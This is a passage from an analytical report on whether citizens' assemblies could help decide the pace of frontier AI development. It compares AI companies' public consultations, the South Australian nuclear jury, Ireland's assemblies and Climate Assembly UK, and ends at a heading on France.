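Three leading AI companies have consulted the public about their products, and they mostly chose the subjects themselves.

| Company and year | Question | Who took part | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | How to deal with bullying in virtual reality | More than 6,300 people in 32 countries | "Mute assist", a tool that detects speech automatically in public virtual worlds |
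| Meta, 2023 | What principles should guide how generative AI engages with users | 1,545 people in four countries | User notifications, an approach to chatbot memory, a more neutral default |
| Meta, 2024 | How AI agents should interact with users and personalise their experience | 887 people in five countries | Meta names no product change |
| OpenAI, 2023 | How the public could help decide the rules for AI | Ten teams, each with its own experiment | A new staff team and further surveys |
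| Anthropic, 2023 | What principles of behaviour the public wants AI to follow | About 1,000 Americans | A test model trained on the answers |

Meta's Community Forums come closest to real assemblies, because Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps run them as online deliberative polls. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists the forum's effects, which are small but real changes. Some of the subjects were difficult. In 2023 participants discussed whether people should be allowed to use chatbots for romantic relationships, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

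But none of the forums' guiding questions was about whether to build more powerful systems, or how fast. Meta considers a topic suitable if it is significant, difficult and broad, and the pace of frontier AI is easily all three. In November 2025 Meta took part in an industry-wide forum that asked 503 people in India and the United States where they saw the most value in AI agents. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) argues that voluntary experiments by companies aren't enough. Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, wants public input built into how companies govern technology, "not to slow innovation, but to ground it in lived experience". An organiser who holds that view is unlikely to ask members whether to slow down.

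The 2024 forum also shows how a sponsor can shift a result when summarising it. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants preferred that users actively choose what an AI agent remembers about them, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that they supported memory "as long as transparency and user controls are in place". Meta's summary isn't false, but memory that is on by default and can be turned off would satisfy its version and not Stanford's. Meta adds that "personal superintelligence" is on the horizon and will be deeply empowering, although neither of the forum's two questions was about superintelligence. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they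 see (Meta 2025). There is no sign that the forum led to this decision, but Meta could defend it more easily by quoting its own summary than by quoting Stanford's.

A company can benefit from a forum even if it changes nothing. After the 2024 discussions, more participants used AI (in Turkey the share rose from nearly 70% to 84%), and fewer agreed that proactive agents are intrusive. Because this forum had a control group of about 1,000 people, it provides stronger evidence than the Swiss and Belgian assemblies that deliberating can make people like AI more. However, participants were judging useful assistants, not the risk of extinction.

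OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme was more a competition for process designers than a public consultation. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, received $100,000 each. Reuters' *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software* (2024) reported that the company then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. Because the survey compared people's views with rules the company had already written, its staff still decided what the rules covered.

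Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went further in one respect, because Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public supplied. In some areas the model's answers were less biased than those of the standard model. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, written by a small internal team with help from outside experts and Claude itself. The public had no part in it, as Landemore complained in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* in August 2026.

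Landemore advised OpenAI on its programme, and she writes that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". She calls on Meta to replace its one-off pilots with a permanent institution. Yet in the same essay she argues for a global consultation through these companies' chatbots, as a fast first step before slower assemblies. She acknowledges that if one company's model wrote the draft, everything in it would trace back to an interested party, with no independent record to check it against. A debate among several models would leave more of a record, but a few companies would still control them all. She wants people to check and correct the draft later, and the United Nations to ensure that the companies don't own the process.

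These safeguards would come after the companies had collected the answers and produced the first text. That may be tolerable for a question about how chatbots should talk to people, but it is much harder to accept for one about the pace of frontier AI, because the companies' revenue depends on the answer and they have little record of acting on public input.

### Delay and cover

A government can use an assembly to put off a decision. The meetings usually take months, and recruitment and the official reply add more. Meanwhile, ministers can say it would be wrong to act before citizens have spoken. South Korea's president paused work on two reactors while citizens deliberated, but AI companies would presumably keep training new models, so a delay would favour them. Advocates could ask for a temporary limit on the largest training runs during the assembly. Companies would reply that this prejudged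 the result, as critics said of the pause in Korea.

Ministers can also use an assembly to justify a decision they have already made. Suppose they had decided to attract more data centres. They could ask an assembly how local people should share the benefits, and the members could answer sincerely without discussing whether to build the data centres. Ministers could then describe the policy as the work of citizens.

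### The South Australian jury

In 2016 opponents of a nuclear waste plan accused the South Australian government of doing exactly this. In May a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, had recommended that the state pursue a facility for other countries' high-level nuclear waste, which it expected to bring in billions of dollars. The state badly needed jobs, and both the premier, Jay Weatherill, and the opposition were open to the idea. Weatherill was also genuinely enthusiastic about public deliberation.

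The state government paid for the process, and newDemocracy designed it. A first jury of 52 people, chosen by lottery, picked the issues the whole state should discuss. InDaily's *Nuclear jury about the big picture, not manufacturing consent* (2016) reports that one of its architects insisted the aim was to find out whether there was "social consent", not to manufacture it. Officials then visited 120 places and gathered views from more than 50,000 people. A second jury of about 350 heard more than 100 witnesses and had to say under what circumstances, "if any", South Australia could take foreign nuclear waste.

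On 6 November two thirds of the jurors answered that it should not do so under any circumstances. InDaily's *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016) gives their reasons. Aboriginal elders had refused consent, and the jurors thought the government should accept that. Several economists had persuaded them that the income estimates rested on weak assumptions. They also did not trust the state to manage a large project, and listed failures going back to the rescue of a state-owned bank in 1991.

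The opposition leader withdrew his party's support within a week. InDaily's *DUMPED* (2016) quotes a business leader as saying, "Between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead". But the premier, Weatherill (2016), told the state parliament in *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* that the jury opposed the plan "in its current form", which is much weaker than "under any circumstances". He cited a survey of 4,000 residents in which 43% supported pursuing a facility and 37% opposed it. He proposed a referendum, with a veto for the local Aboriginal community, if the opposition returned to the project. The New Daily's *Weatherill rejects SA nuclear-waste dump plan once and for all* (2017) reports that he abandoned both the plan and the referendum in June 2017.

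Carson takes the verdict as clear evidence that a government cannot control the outcome of such a jury. It is at least good evidence that controlling the subject, the timetable and much of the publicity isn't always enough. Clumsy steering may even have hurt the government. Its agency had distributed one-sided leaflets across the state, against newDemocracy's advice, and jurors showed facilitators copies as proof that ministers had already decided. But successful capture would be harder to spot, because if a government quietly narrows the question and the members agree with it, nobody has much reason to write a candid review.

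World Nuclear News' *Going nuclear in South Australia?* reports that some people in the nuclear industry thought the question encouraged jurors to answer no. This is a weak excuse, because a juror needed to think of only one acceptable set of circumstances to answer yes. The question to the British embryo-editing jury leaned towards yes for the same reason.

The gap between the jury and the survey is more puzzling. Even if the 20% of survey respondents who took neither side had all joined the opponents, opposition would have reached only 57%, against about 67% on the jury. Sampling error for a random group of 328, the number of jurors at the final sessions, is about five points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The jurors may have changed their minds after hearing the economists and the Aboriginal witnesses, or people who disliked the plan may have been more willing to give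 up three weekends. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* claims that selection favoured people who opted in, while Carson found the selection remarkably free of bias. A survey of the jurors before they started would help to tell these explanations apart.

Pressure among jurors may also have affected the outcome. Late in the process, a group of jurors began wearing red dots on their name tags to signal "no". newDemocracy recorded about 30 comments from people who felt intimidated. Carson estimated that about 5% of jurors, or some 16 people, held strong views, which is far too few to produce a two-thirds majority without persuading many others.

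Whatever the cause, Weatherill misjudged the result. He had the backing of an expert inquiry, early cross-party support and more residents in favour than against. Safety advocates start with more public support than he did, at least in American polls, but they could make a similar mistake. The South Australians objected partly to the institution that would run the facility. Somebody would also have to enforce an AI slowdown, and assembly members who fear AI may still refuse to give a government they distrust new powers over computing.

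### How advocates would look to opponents

An AI company would see an assembly sponsored by safety advocates much as anti-nuclear campaigners saw the South Australian jury. The Ecologist's *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump* called that jury a key part of an attempt to "manufacture support", though it celebrated the jury's verdict.

People can suspect capture on little evidence. Critics of the jury claimed that newDemocracy's founder, Luca Belgiorno-Nettis, whose family foundation funds the organisation, had energy interests through Transfield Holdings. According to Carson, he had none. Transfield had once invested heavily in solar power, which if anything would have given it a reason to oppose nuclear power, but it had left that business in 2014. newDemocracy decided not to correct the story during the jury, and afterwards still wasn't sure that this was the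 right decision.

A safety group that paid for an assembly would be accused, correctly, of wanting a particular answer. Opponents of Pull the Plug could add that its anonymous backer in the AI industry may profit if a slowdown hurts a rival. Even a fair assembly would have trouble convincing a sceptical minister if campaigners had chosen the question and hired the staff.

Sponsoring an assembly is therefore a poor strategy for safety advocates. People believed the South Australian verdict partly because it went against the government that had asked for it. Similarly, an assembly sponsored by safety advocates would be most credible if it rejected a pause. A recommendation to pause would be much more persuasive from an assembly that an AI company or a pro-growth government had commissioned.

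Advocates could also harm a neutral assembly without meaning to. A few members wearing PauseAI badges could do the same damage as the red dots, so campaigners would need to show restraint.

### Safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent operator | The sponsor's staff running the sessions or rewriting the report | A loaded question or an impossible timetable set by the commissioner |
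| Balanced oversight board | One side choosing all the speakers and briefings | Errors by a board that starts late or knows little about deliberation |
| Published evidence | False or one-sided briefings that nobody outside can check | Leaflets from outside, or pressure between members |
| Members' right to call witnesses | Organisers leaving out a whole point of view | Members not knowing whom to ask, or witnesses refusing |
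| Deadline for the government's reply | Ministers quietly shelving the report | A prompt refusal, or a reply that postpones the decision |

South Australia had weak versions of several of these safeguards. newDemocracy was independent but did not have the final say over the process. The advisory board's members knew about criminal juries and market research but not about deliberation, and they first met newDemocracy on the morning the first jury began. An operator's contract should therefore state which decisions the commissioner cannot overrule, and the board should start work before anybody writes the question.

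The government replied to the jury nine days after the verdict, faster than most deadlines would require, but the plan still remained unresolved for seven months. A useful deadline would also require the government to explain why it rejected any recommendation, as in Ireland. Companies could still lobby against the recommendations ministers accepted.

The right to call witnesses is especially valuable in an assembly on AI, because AI companies hold much of the evidence. Members who heard about the attack on Hugging Face could ask to question the engineers who investigated it. A company could decline to send them, but its refusal would be on the public record.

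None of the five safeguards determines who writes the question. The best model may be South Australia's first jury, which let a separate group of citizens decide what mattered before the main jury met. Both the jurors and the government were pleased with how it worked. If a smaller jury set the agenda for an assembly on AI, it would be much harder for a company, a minister or a campaign group to control it. But the smaller jury might leave out loss of control, as the Swiss members did when they chose their own subjects. Advocates who wanted the main assembly to consider the pace of frontier AI would first have to persuade the smaller jury to include it.

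## What does Ireland show about turning deliberation into law?

Ministers can shelve an assembly's report even if nobody captured the assembly. To show that this need not happen, campaigners usually cite Ireland. Voters there legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018, both times after a group that included randomly selected citizens recommended it. Bridgewater (2018), in *The Irish Citizens’ Assembly on the 8th Amendment is a model*, urges other democracies to copy the abortion assembly. Courant (2021), in *Citizens’ Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms*, doubts that there is a single Irish model to copy. He watched every session of the abortion assembly and interviewed 44 people involved in the Irish process. He had no part in organising the assembly, whereas much of the other research is by David Farrell, Jane Suiter and Clodagh Harris, political scientists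 who had advised an earlier Irish assembly.

### From a resolution to a statute

In Ireland the government proposes an assembly and parliament establishes it by resolution. The assembly then works independently of both, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *About Citizens' Assemblies*. In 2016 parliament gave a new assembly five topics, beginning with the Eighth Amendment, which voters had added to the constitution in 1983. The amendment gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's (Eoin Carolan, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, 2017). Parliament could not legalise abortion in most circumstances until another referendum changed it.

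| Step | Date | Months since the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's resolution | July 2016 | 0 |
| Official launch of the assembly | October 2016 | 3 |
| Members' vote on abortion | April 2017 | 9 |
| Report to parliament | 29 June 2017 | 11 |
| Report of the parliamentary committee | December 2017 | 17 |
| Referendum bill | March 2018 | 20 |
| Referendum | 25 May 2018 | 22 |
| Statute | December 2018 | 29 |

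The assembly had 99 members and a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, as its chair. It spent five weekends on abortion and received more than 12,000 written submissions. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports that members voted 79 to 12 against keeping the amendment in full.

They then voted on what the law should allow, and 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reason. Of that group, 48% would have allowed it only up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, 44% up to 22 weeks and 8% at any stage, according to the Citizens' Assembly's published ballot results. So about 31% of the voting members wanted a 12-week limit, 33% wanted a later limit or none, and 36% wanted something stricter. The law of December 2018 set the limit at 12 weeks, which was the middle position, and a majority of the voting members would have preferred it to any stricter rule.

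A committee of both houses of parliament studied the report and agreed that the amendment should go, but it wanted to delete the clause without replacing it. Three members who opposed abortion refused to sign and published a minority report. The government's bill returned to the assembly's approach of replacing the clause, as the Hansard Society's *Bridging representative and direct democracy* explains. The new wording let parliament legislate on abortion.

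The bill passed the referendum with 66.4% of the vote, on a turnout of almost 65%. Voters and assembly members answered different questions, although supporters of assemblies often compare this figure with the members' 64%. Voters decided whether parliament could legislate, but they knew roughly what law the government intended. The two groups were much further apart on the old clause, which 87% of members had voted against keeping in full.

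### Six questions put to voters

The marriage referendum came out of an earlier body, the Constitutional Convention, which met from 2012 to 2014. It had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In April 2013, 79% of its members voted for same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it 25 months later.

On the same day in 2015, voters refused to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21, which the Convention had also proposed. Courant blames poor publicity and writes that most voters learned of the age question only when they arrived to vote. In October 2018, almost 65% voted to remove the offence of blasphemy from the constitution, as the Convention had recommended.

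Two more referendums, in March 2024, followed an assembly on gender equality. About 67.7% voted against extending the constitution's idea of the family beyond marriage, and about 73.9% voted against replacing a passage about women's duties in the home with one about care within families. A cross-party committee had considered the assembly's recommendations and drafted wording for both amendments, but the government put forward its own text, to the disbelief even of parliamentarians who wanted change, according to the Irish news site The Journal.

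Irish voters have approved three of the six proposals that came out of these bodies. Whether the government kept to the assembly's text probably explains only some of these results. It broadly did so in 2018 and won, and changing the wording probably hurt its chances in 2024, because the change divided people who would otherwise have campaigned together. But the presidential proposal lost because hardly anyone had heard of it, and a better-drafted amendment on care might have lost too.

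### How many recommendations became policy?

Nobody appears to have published a count for all the Irish assemblies. The closest is a table Farrell compiled for politicalreform.ie's *What happens after a citizens assembly* (2018), which Courant updated to 2020. The table below combines the updated table with later reports.

| Body | What happened to its recommendations |
|---|---|
| Constitutional Convention, 2012–14 | Referendums on three of ten topics, two of which passed. The government put most of the changes to parliamentary procedure into effect and rejected both proposals on economic and social rights. |
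| Citizens' Assembly, 2016–18 | New abortion law. Some influence on climate policy. The health minister considered some proposals on ageing. The government had not responded on two topics by 2020. |
| Gender equality, 2020–21 | Both referendums failed in 2024. |
| Dublin's local government, 2022 | Departments were still drafting a reply in May 2024. |
| Biodiversity, 2022 | The government says over 90% are "implemented, or in progress". |
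| Drugs, 2023 | A parliamentary committee backed decriminalising possession in June 2026. The government has not promised to do so. |

A rough estimate is that 30% to 40% of the Convention's recommendations took effect. Courant mentions 40 recommendations in his text, but the entries in his table add up to 38. Two concerned marriage, two blasphemy and 12 parliamentary procedure. If the government carried out all four on marriage and blasphemy and between seven and 11 of those on procedure, then 11 to 15 of the 38 took effect. This estimate is generous, since some of the legislation that was to follow the marriage vote was still in progress in 2020.

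The same calculation is impossible for the later assemblies. The biodiversity figure comes from the Government of Ireland's *Government publishes response to recommendations of the Citizens’ Assembly on Biodiversity Loss*, which is the government's assessment of its own work, and "in progress" could mean a drafted bill or just a meeting. The 2016–18 assembly made 15 recommendations on referendums and fixed-term parliaments, and the government had not replied to any of them two years later. An Irish Times opinion piece, *We may have overdone it on citizens’ assemblies*, complained that governments had ignored or rejected many recommendations. An overall percentage would not mean much anyway, because it would give a change in parliamentary timetables the same weight as legal abortion.

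Irish governments have since become less enthusiastic about assemblies. The Journal reports that the government has set up none since the 2024 defeats, that a promised assembly on education never happened, and that the coalition's 2025 programme doesn't mention any. It suggests embarrassment as the reason, which is plausible but unproven. The five assemblies since 2016 cost more than €6.8 million, or about €1.4 million each, according to Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* (2025).

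Progress on drugs has been slow. The assembly wanted the state to treat possession for personal use mainly as a health matter. A parliamentary committee took until 24 June 2026 to publish its final report (Hosford, 2026, *Oireachtas committee backs decriminalisation of drugs for personal use*). The committee on abortion had taken about six months. The governing parties have promised only to send people caught with drugs to health services. Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach (prime minister), responded that Ireland's approach had already been mostly "health led" for 20 years (MyJoyOnline, *Ireland considers health-led approach as committee pushes for drug possession decriminalisation*).

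### Why abortion and marriage succeeded

The constitution is part of the explanation. Only a referendum can change it, so Irish politicians take less of a risk if they first find out what a cross-section of voters concludes after studying the question. Courant thinks this requirement explains much of their interest in deliberation, and warns against mistaking that interest for a deep belief in participation. The requirement also meant that politicians had to put the abortion amendment to a vote or leave it alone, and could not quietly carry out part of the recommendation.

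The parties also wanted someone else to take a position on abortion first. The Convention had included politicians, and both they and the citizens thought the mixture worked well, but the assembly on abortion had none. Courant attributes this to fear of losing votes. One member of parliament told him that some voters had made clear on the doorstep that abortion alone would decide their vote. An assembly let party leaders postpone taking a side and then point to the citizens' conclusion. Small left-wing parties that supported abortion rights objected for this reason, and accused the government of "kicking the can down the road".

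Campaigners had worked on abortion for much longer than the assembly had. OECD OPSI's *The Irish Citizens’ Assembly* notes that abortion had been a subject of public debate and referendums for more than 25 years. The 29 months from the resolution to the statute came at the end of a dispute that had lasted since at least 1983. Campaigning also continued after the members voted. When Leo Varadkar, then Taoiseach, said he did not know whether the public would go as far as the assembly, demonstrators carried signs telling him to listen to the assembly.

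Public opinion had already moved before the assembly voted. In a poll published a month earlier, in March 2017, only 16% of the public wanted to keep the amendment as it was. Exit polls later suggested that many people had made up their minds before the official referendum campaign began. Repeal might well have passed without an assembly.

The assembly probably had more effect on the terms of the new law. Before it met, most Irish voters supported abortion only in certain circumstances, such as rape or a threat to the woman's health. The members went further, and politicians and then voters followed. Researchers cited by Courant found that 66% of people knew about the assembly at the time of the referendum, and that these people were more likely to vote yes. This is limited evidence that the assembly changed votes, because people who follow politics closely were probably more likely to know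 about it, and they may differ from other voters in many ways. The same researchers found that personal trust in the assembly made no difference to how people voted, which is hard to explain if voters were taking its advice.

Farrell, Suiter and Harris can fairly claim that Irish deliberation has led to constitutional change, which few assemblies elsewhere have achieved. But Courant asks whether commentators would still call Ireland a model if its assemblies had advised against same-sex marriage and abortion. He admits that he supported both reforms beforehand, as did many of the academics who praised the results.

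### The complaint of bias

Anti-abortion groups said that the assembly was biased, and some protested before it had met. The protests were small, with fewer than 30 people at the launch and no more than six at the hotel where members later deliberated. One complaint was about the witnesses. SPUC's *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, from a British anti-abortion group, points to evidence from a doctor at BPAS, which provides abortions in Britain, and from a researcher at the Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights. The Loop's *Can citizens’ assemblies save our ailing democracies?* quotes critics who called the process a "stitch up, not democracy".

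The organisers argue in the assembly's defence that members heard from advocacy groups on both sides as well as experts, that anyone could watch the full sessions online, and that the final ballot was secret. It is also hard to argue that the membership was stacked against the amendment, since 13% of the assembly voted to keep it in full, compared with 16% of the public in the March poll. With only 91 votes cast, the margin of error is about seven points, so that difference is not meaningful.

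The charge is harder to dismiss when it comes to the terms of a new law, on which members were more liberal than the public had been. Hearing the evidence may have changed their minds, or the assembly may have attracted more liberal people. The Loop reports that people who are well educated, interested in politics or dissatisfied with the status quo are more likely to take part in Irish assemblies. An employee of the polling company also caused a scandal by recruiting seven replacement members through friends and family, but those seven attended only one weekend, in January 2018, long after the assembly had voted on abortion.

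The referendum is the best reply to complaints that the assembly was biased. A biased assembly might have got its proposal onto the ballot, but it could not have made two thirds of voters support it. Even some opponents seem to have accepted the method, since three anti-abortion members of parliament later asked for a new citizens' assembly on alternatives to abortion. An assembly on AI would face the same complaints about its witnesses, but it could not answer them this way without a referendum.

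### Could the same route work for frontier AI?

Ireland may soon test this with an assembly on AI. Its parliamentary committee on AI called for a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology in December 2025, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported, and repeated the call in June 2026. The government does not appear to have replied. James Geoghegan, the committee's vice-chair, belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. In the party's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says the assembly should consider how the country deals with the transformation AI will bring, and mentions jobs and online safety. With such a broad brief, the assembly's members might never discuss the pace of frontier AI development, just as the Swiss members, whose brief was also broad, did not.

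One of the Irish conditions already holds for AI, at least in America, where most people tell pollsters they want development to slow down. The others are mostly missing. PauseAI has existed only since 2023, and few politicians expect to lose their seats over AI, so most have little reason to hand the issue to an assembly. That could change quickly if an accident made AI as politically risky for candidates as abortion was in Ireland.

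Most countries, including Ireland, could restrict AI companies without a referendum, so the topics that Irish governments could settle by ordinary law or policy are a better comparison than abortion. On climate change, the 2016–18 assembly made 13 recommendations, a special parliamentary committee considered them, the lower house declared a climate emergency and the government published a plan. That is a respectable result, but Courant credits the assembly with only "some influence" on the plan. On ageing, the health minister said he was considering some of the proposals but would not accept all of them. Advocates could expect results in this range from an assembly on AI, with ministers choosing the parts they liked.

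A government could promise a referendum on AI even if the law did not require one. British Columbia promised a referendum on its voting system in 2004, before knowing what its citizens' assembly would propose. The proposal won 58% of the vote, short of the 60% it needed. In Iceland, randomly selected citizens helped choose the themes of a new constitution, which voters backed in 2012, but the next parliament refused to approve it. Safety advocates would do better to ask for a parliamentary committee with a deadline, followed by a vote on a bill. These are the middle steps of the Irish route, and they don't depend on the constitution.

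AI would be a harder subject for an assembly than abortion was. Courant borrows a distinction between closed problems, where people must choose among known and conflicting solutions, and open ones, which need new ideas. Abortion was a closed problem and climate change an open one. He found that the assembly's procedures were excellent on abortion but got worse on climate, where the chair and the expert advisers rejected most of the changes that members wanted to make to the ballot. Sometimes the chair settled a disagreement by listening for shouts of "no", and one member called the voting "very sloppy". Experts gain influence when members struggle to frame the options themselves, and members would struggle more with frontier AI. Asking a single question, such as whether to pause, would bring AI closer to a closed problem. But the facts behind that question would keep changing, whereas the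 Eighth Amendment had the same wording in 2016 as in 1983.

Irish abortion law governs what doctors in Ireland may do, but no Irish law can stop a training run in California. Naoise Ó Cearúil, who now chairs the AI committee, wants an international agreement on how companies develop AI and compares it to treaties on nuclear energy, according to The Irish Times' *Europe at ‘critical moment’ to regulate AI* (2026). Many of the rules that apply in Ireland come from the European Union, where an Irish assembly could influence only one government's position. *Ireland Targets AI Omnibus, Child Safety in EU Presidency Agenda* (Carolan, 2026) reports that the Irish government planned to use its six months in the EU's rotating presidency to push to roll back parts of the bloc's digital rules.

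European rules do have some effect abroad. Witnesses told the Irish committee that companies would rather meet Europe's standards than maintain separate products for different places, according to Mondaq's *Oireachtas Joint Committee On Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*. This gives Europe some power over what companies sell there, but much less over what they build in their laboratories.

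Commercial opposition may be the biggest difference between abortion and AI. Opponents of abortion had committed supporters and many votes, but no industry stood to lose billions if abortion became legal. AI companies and data-centre operators do have such a stake. Ireland has an unusual number of data centres, which already use more than a fifth of its electricity. The Irish Times' *Separate ‘good AI’ from ‘bad AI’ in deciding data centre policy* (2026) reports that a professor of climate justice told the AI committee an industry narrative of inevitability had "captured governments". The committee has recommended that Ireland not try to dilute the EU's AI Act.

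Irish assemblies have rarely tested whether a government will accept costly recommendations. Courant was struck that politicians gave the Convention and the 2016–18 assembly no directly economic topics, although the first calls for reform came during a financial crisis. The Convention chose two subjects itself, one of which was economic, social and cultural rights. It wanted people to be able to enforce these rights in court, which would have committed the state to spending on housing and health. The government rejected the idea outright. *A to-do list for Government* (2026), a January column in The Irish Times, was still calling for it. One refusal is weak evidence, but a slowdown of frontier AI would cost a major industry a lot of money, which none of the three proposals that Irish voters approved would have done.

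## What did the climate movement gain by campaigning for assemblies?

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions costs major industries money, so climate assemblies are a harder test of whether governments will listen than most Irish assemblies were. They are also the closest precedent for a campaign on AI. Extinction Rebellion, a protest group founded in Britain in 2018, warned of catastrophe, doubted that elected politicians would prevent it, and made a citizens' assembly one of its three demands. In March 2026 a volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK applied the same three demands to AI.

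### What Extinction Rebellion asked for

Extinction Rebellion blames electoral politics for more than 40 years of inadequate action on the climate. People chosen by lottery, unlike politicians, don't have to win votes soon or raise money from donors. The group's online toolkit for activists also argues that people might accept sacrifices more readily if other ordinary citizens had worked out the terms. Some climate measures have failed because people thought them unfair, such as the French petrol tax that set off the gilets jaunes (yellow vests) protests.

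Extinction Rebellion's *Response to Select Committees announcing a Citizens’ Assembly* (2019) lists the group's demand that the government set up a citizens' assembly on climate and ecological justice and "be led by" its decisions, alongside a demand for net zero emissions by 2025. These demands fit together badly. The toolkit tells activists that the group isn't saying what should be done and that the people should decide, but setting a 2025 deadline already decides the biggest question. Campaigners who call for both a pause and an assembly on the pace of AI have the same problem.

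In April 2019 the group's protests brought parts of London to a standstill, and in June six parliamentary committees announced an assembly. The Week's *Citizens’ assembly to tackle climate emergency* presented this as MPs agreeing to the group's demand. The protests may well have helped, but MPs also wanted an assembly because the government had just adopted the 2050 net zero target, and somebody had to work out how people would live with it.

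The assembly was much weaker than the one Extinction Rebellion had demanded. The group wanted ministers to follow the members' decisions, and an independent body to stop ministers influencing the agenda or the evidence. It also wanted members to choose the target date and to consider justice between rich and poor countries. The select committees that set the assembly's task can question ministers but cannot make policy, and they asked only how Britain should reach net zero by 2050.

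In *Initial thoughts about Climate Assembly UK* (2020), Extinction Rebellion complained that the assembly had "no teeth", but promised not to disrupt it and said it neither supported nor opposed it. This was sensible, because the members weren't to blame for the question they were given, and a well-run assembly could show the public how the method works.

### Climate Assembly UK

The assembly's 108 members met over six weekends between January and May 2020, the last three online because of the pandemic. The organisers chose members who matched the population in age, education and similar traits, and also in how concerned they were about climate change. An assembly on AI could likewise match its members to the population by how concerned they are about AI.

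*Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021), which Parliament commissioned, found that most discussions were respectful and well reasoned, and that members learned a lot and came to see net zero as more achievable. It also found that more members were concerned about climate change when the assembly began than when they were recruited. Some may have read about the subject once they knew what it was, so the evaluation advises organisers to tell recruits as little as possible about the topic.

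Assembly members wanted an end to sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035, a ban on new gas boilers from 2030 or 2035, and more wind and solar power. They also wanted people to use cars less, but only by 2–5% per decade, a small cut compared with Extinction Rebellion's ambitions.

On the last weekend, members could add their own recommendations. Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* reports that they passed 39 of 41, including one for more transparency about energy companies' dealings with the government, which 94% supported. The two that failed called for a net zero target earlier than 2050. One would have changed the legal target; 35% supported it, 36% opposed it and 28% were unsure or didn't mind. The other would have set a non-binding target; 35% supported it and 40% opposed it.

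This was the closest thing to a test of whether informed citizens would want to move as fast as the movement did, and they didn't vote to. Extinction Rebellion fairly objected that Parliament had not let independent experts question the 2050 date in front of the members. The assembly's own report confirms that members heard no new evidence before voting on their additions. In another vote, 59% wanted further assemblies, which might consider whether 2050 was too late. So the members did not reach the movement's position from what they had learned about climate change in general, but they might have if someone had argued for it.

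On the day of the assembly's final report, Extinction Rebellion (2020) thanked the members for 8,000 hours of work, or about 74 hours each. It criticised the lack of publicity and the fixed date, but did not mention that members had voted on the date. It also wrote that 88% of members wanted a follow-up on what the assembly had left out, when they had asked for a follow-up on which of their recommendations Parliament and the government had taken into account. About a dozen women bared their bodies and locked themselves to Parliament's railings that day to protest against the report's inadequacies, according to Real Media.

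According to the toolkit, Extinction Rebellion would have to abide by an assembly's recommendations even if some of its members disagreed. The group has never had to keep this promise, because no British government has called the assembly it asked for.

### What ministers did with the report

In 2021 the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy gave MPs its account of how government policy compared with the recommendations. The table covers some of the main recommendations.

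| Recommendation | Government position in 2021 |
|---|---|
| End sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 | End sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030, and make all new cars zero-emission from 2035 |
| More wind and solar power | Quadruple offshore wind capacity to 40 gigawatts by 2030 |
| Ban new gas boilers from 2030 or 2035 | A "gradual move away" from fossil-fuel boilers over 15 years |
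| Cut car use by 2–5% per decade | Money for public transport, cycling and walking, but no figure for car use |
| Speed up low-carbon flying | Research funding, and consultation on rules for cleaner fuel |

The government's agreement with these recommendations doesn't show that they influenced policy. The department wrote that many were "in line with government policy", but ministers might have chosen the same policies without them. The 2030 date for cars is the strongest evidence of influence, since ministers announced it two months after the report. Even so, the department claimed only that the findings had added to its evidence and were informing several strategies. It replied more vaguely to less convenient recommendations, such as a ban on boilers.

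Ministers had said they would reply to the assembly's report point by point. The House of Commons' *Climate Assembly UK* (2021), a committee's account published ten months after the report, criticises ministers for dropping the idea. They formally declined to reply in this way in September 2021, according to The Icon's *Government responds to BEIS Committee’s Climate Assembly report*. Assembly members therefore never got the explanation that 88% of them had asked for. An Irish-style duty to give reasons would have forced ministers to explain, for example, why they would not set a figure for car use.

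Elstub and colleagues attribute the assembly's limited influence on policy partly to low public awareness and to splitting members into topic groups, so that no one considered the whole plan. It had less influence on the committees because its report was 556 pages long and because the 2019 election replaced many of the MPs who had commissioned the assembly. The organisers of an assembly on AI could avoid most of these problems, but they could not prevent an election from replacing the MPs who commissioned it.

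Scotland's climate assembly made 81 recommendations, and the government had six months to respond. The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly* says the assembly gave ministers "a mandate to act" on some of their hardest problems, which is what AI campaigners hope to hear from a minister. But the document also says this effect is hard to quantify, and the government rejected some recommendations because it lacked the necessary powers. A British government could reject recommendations about AI companies in California for the same reason.

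### France and the promise of "no filter"

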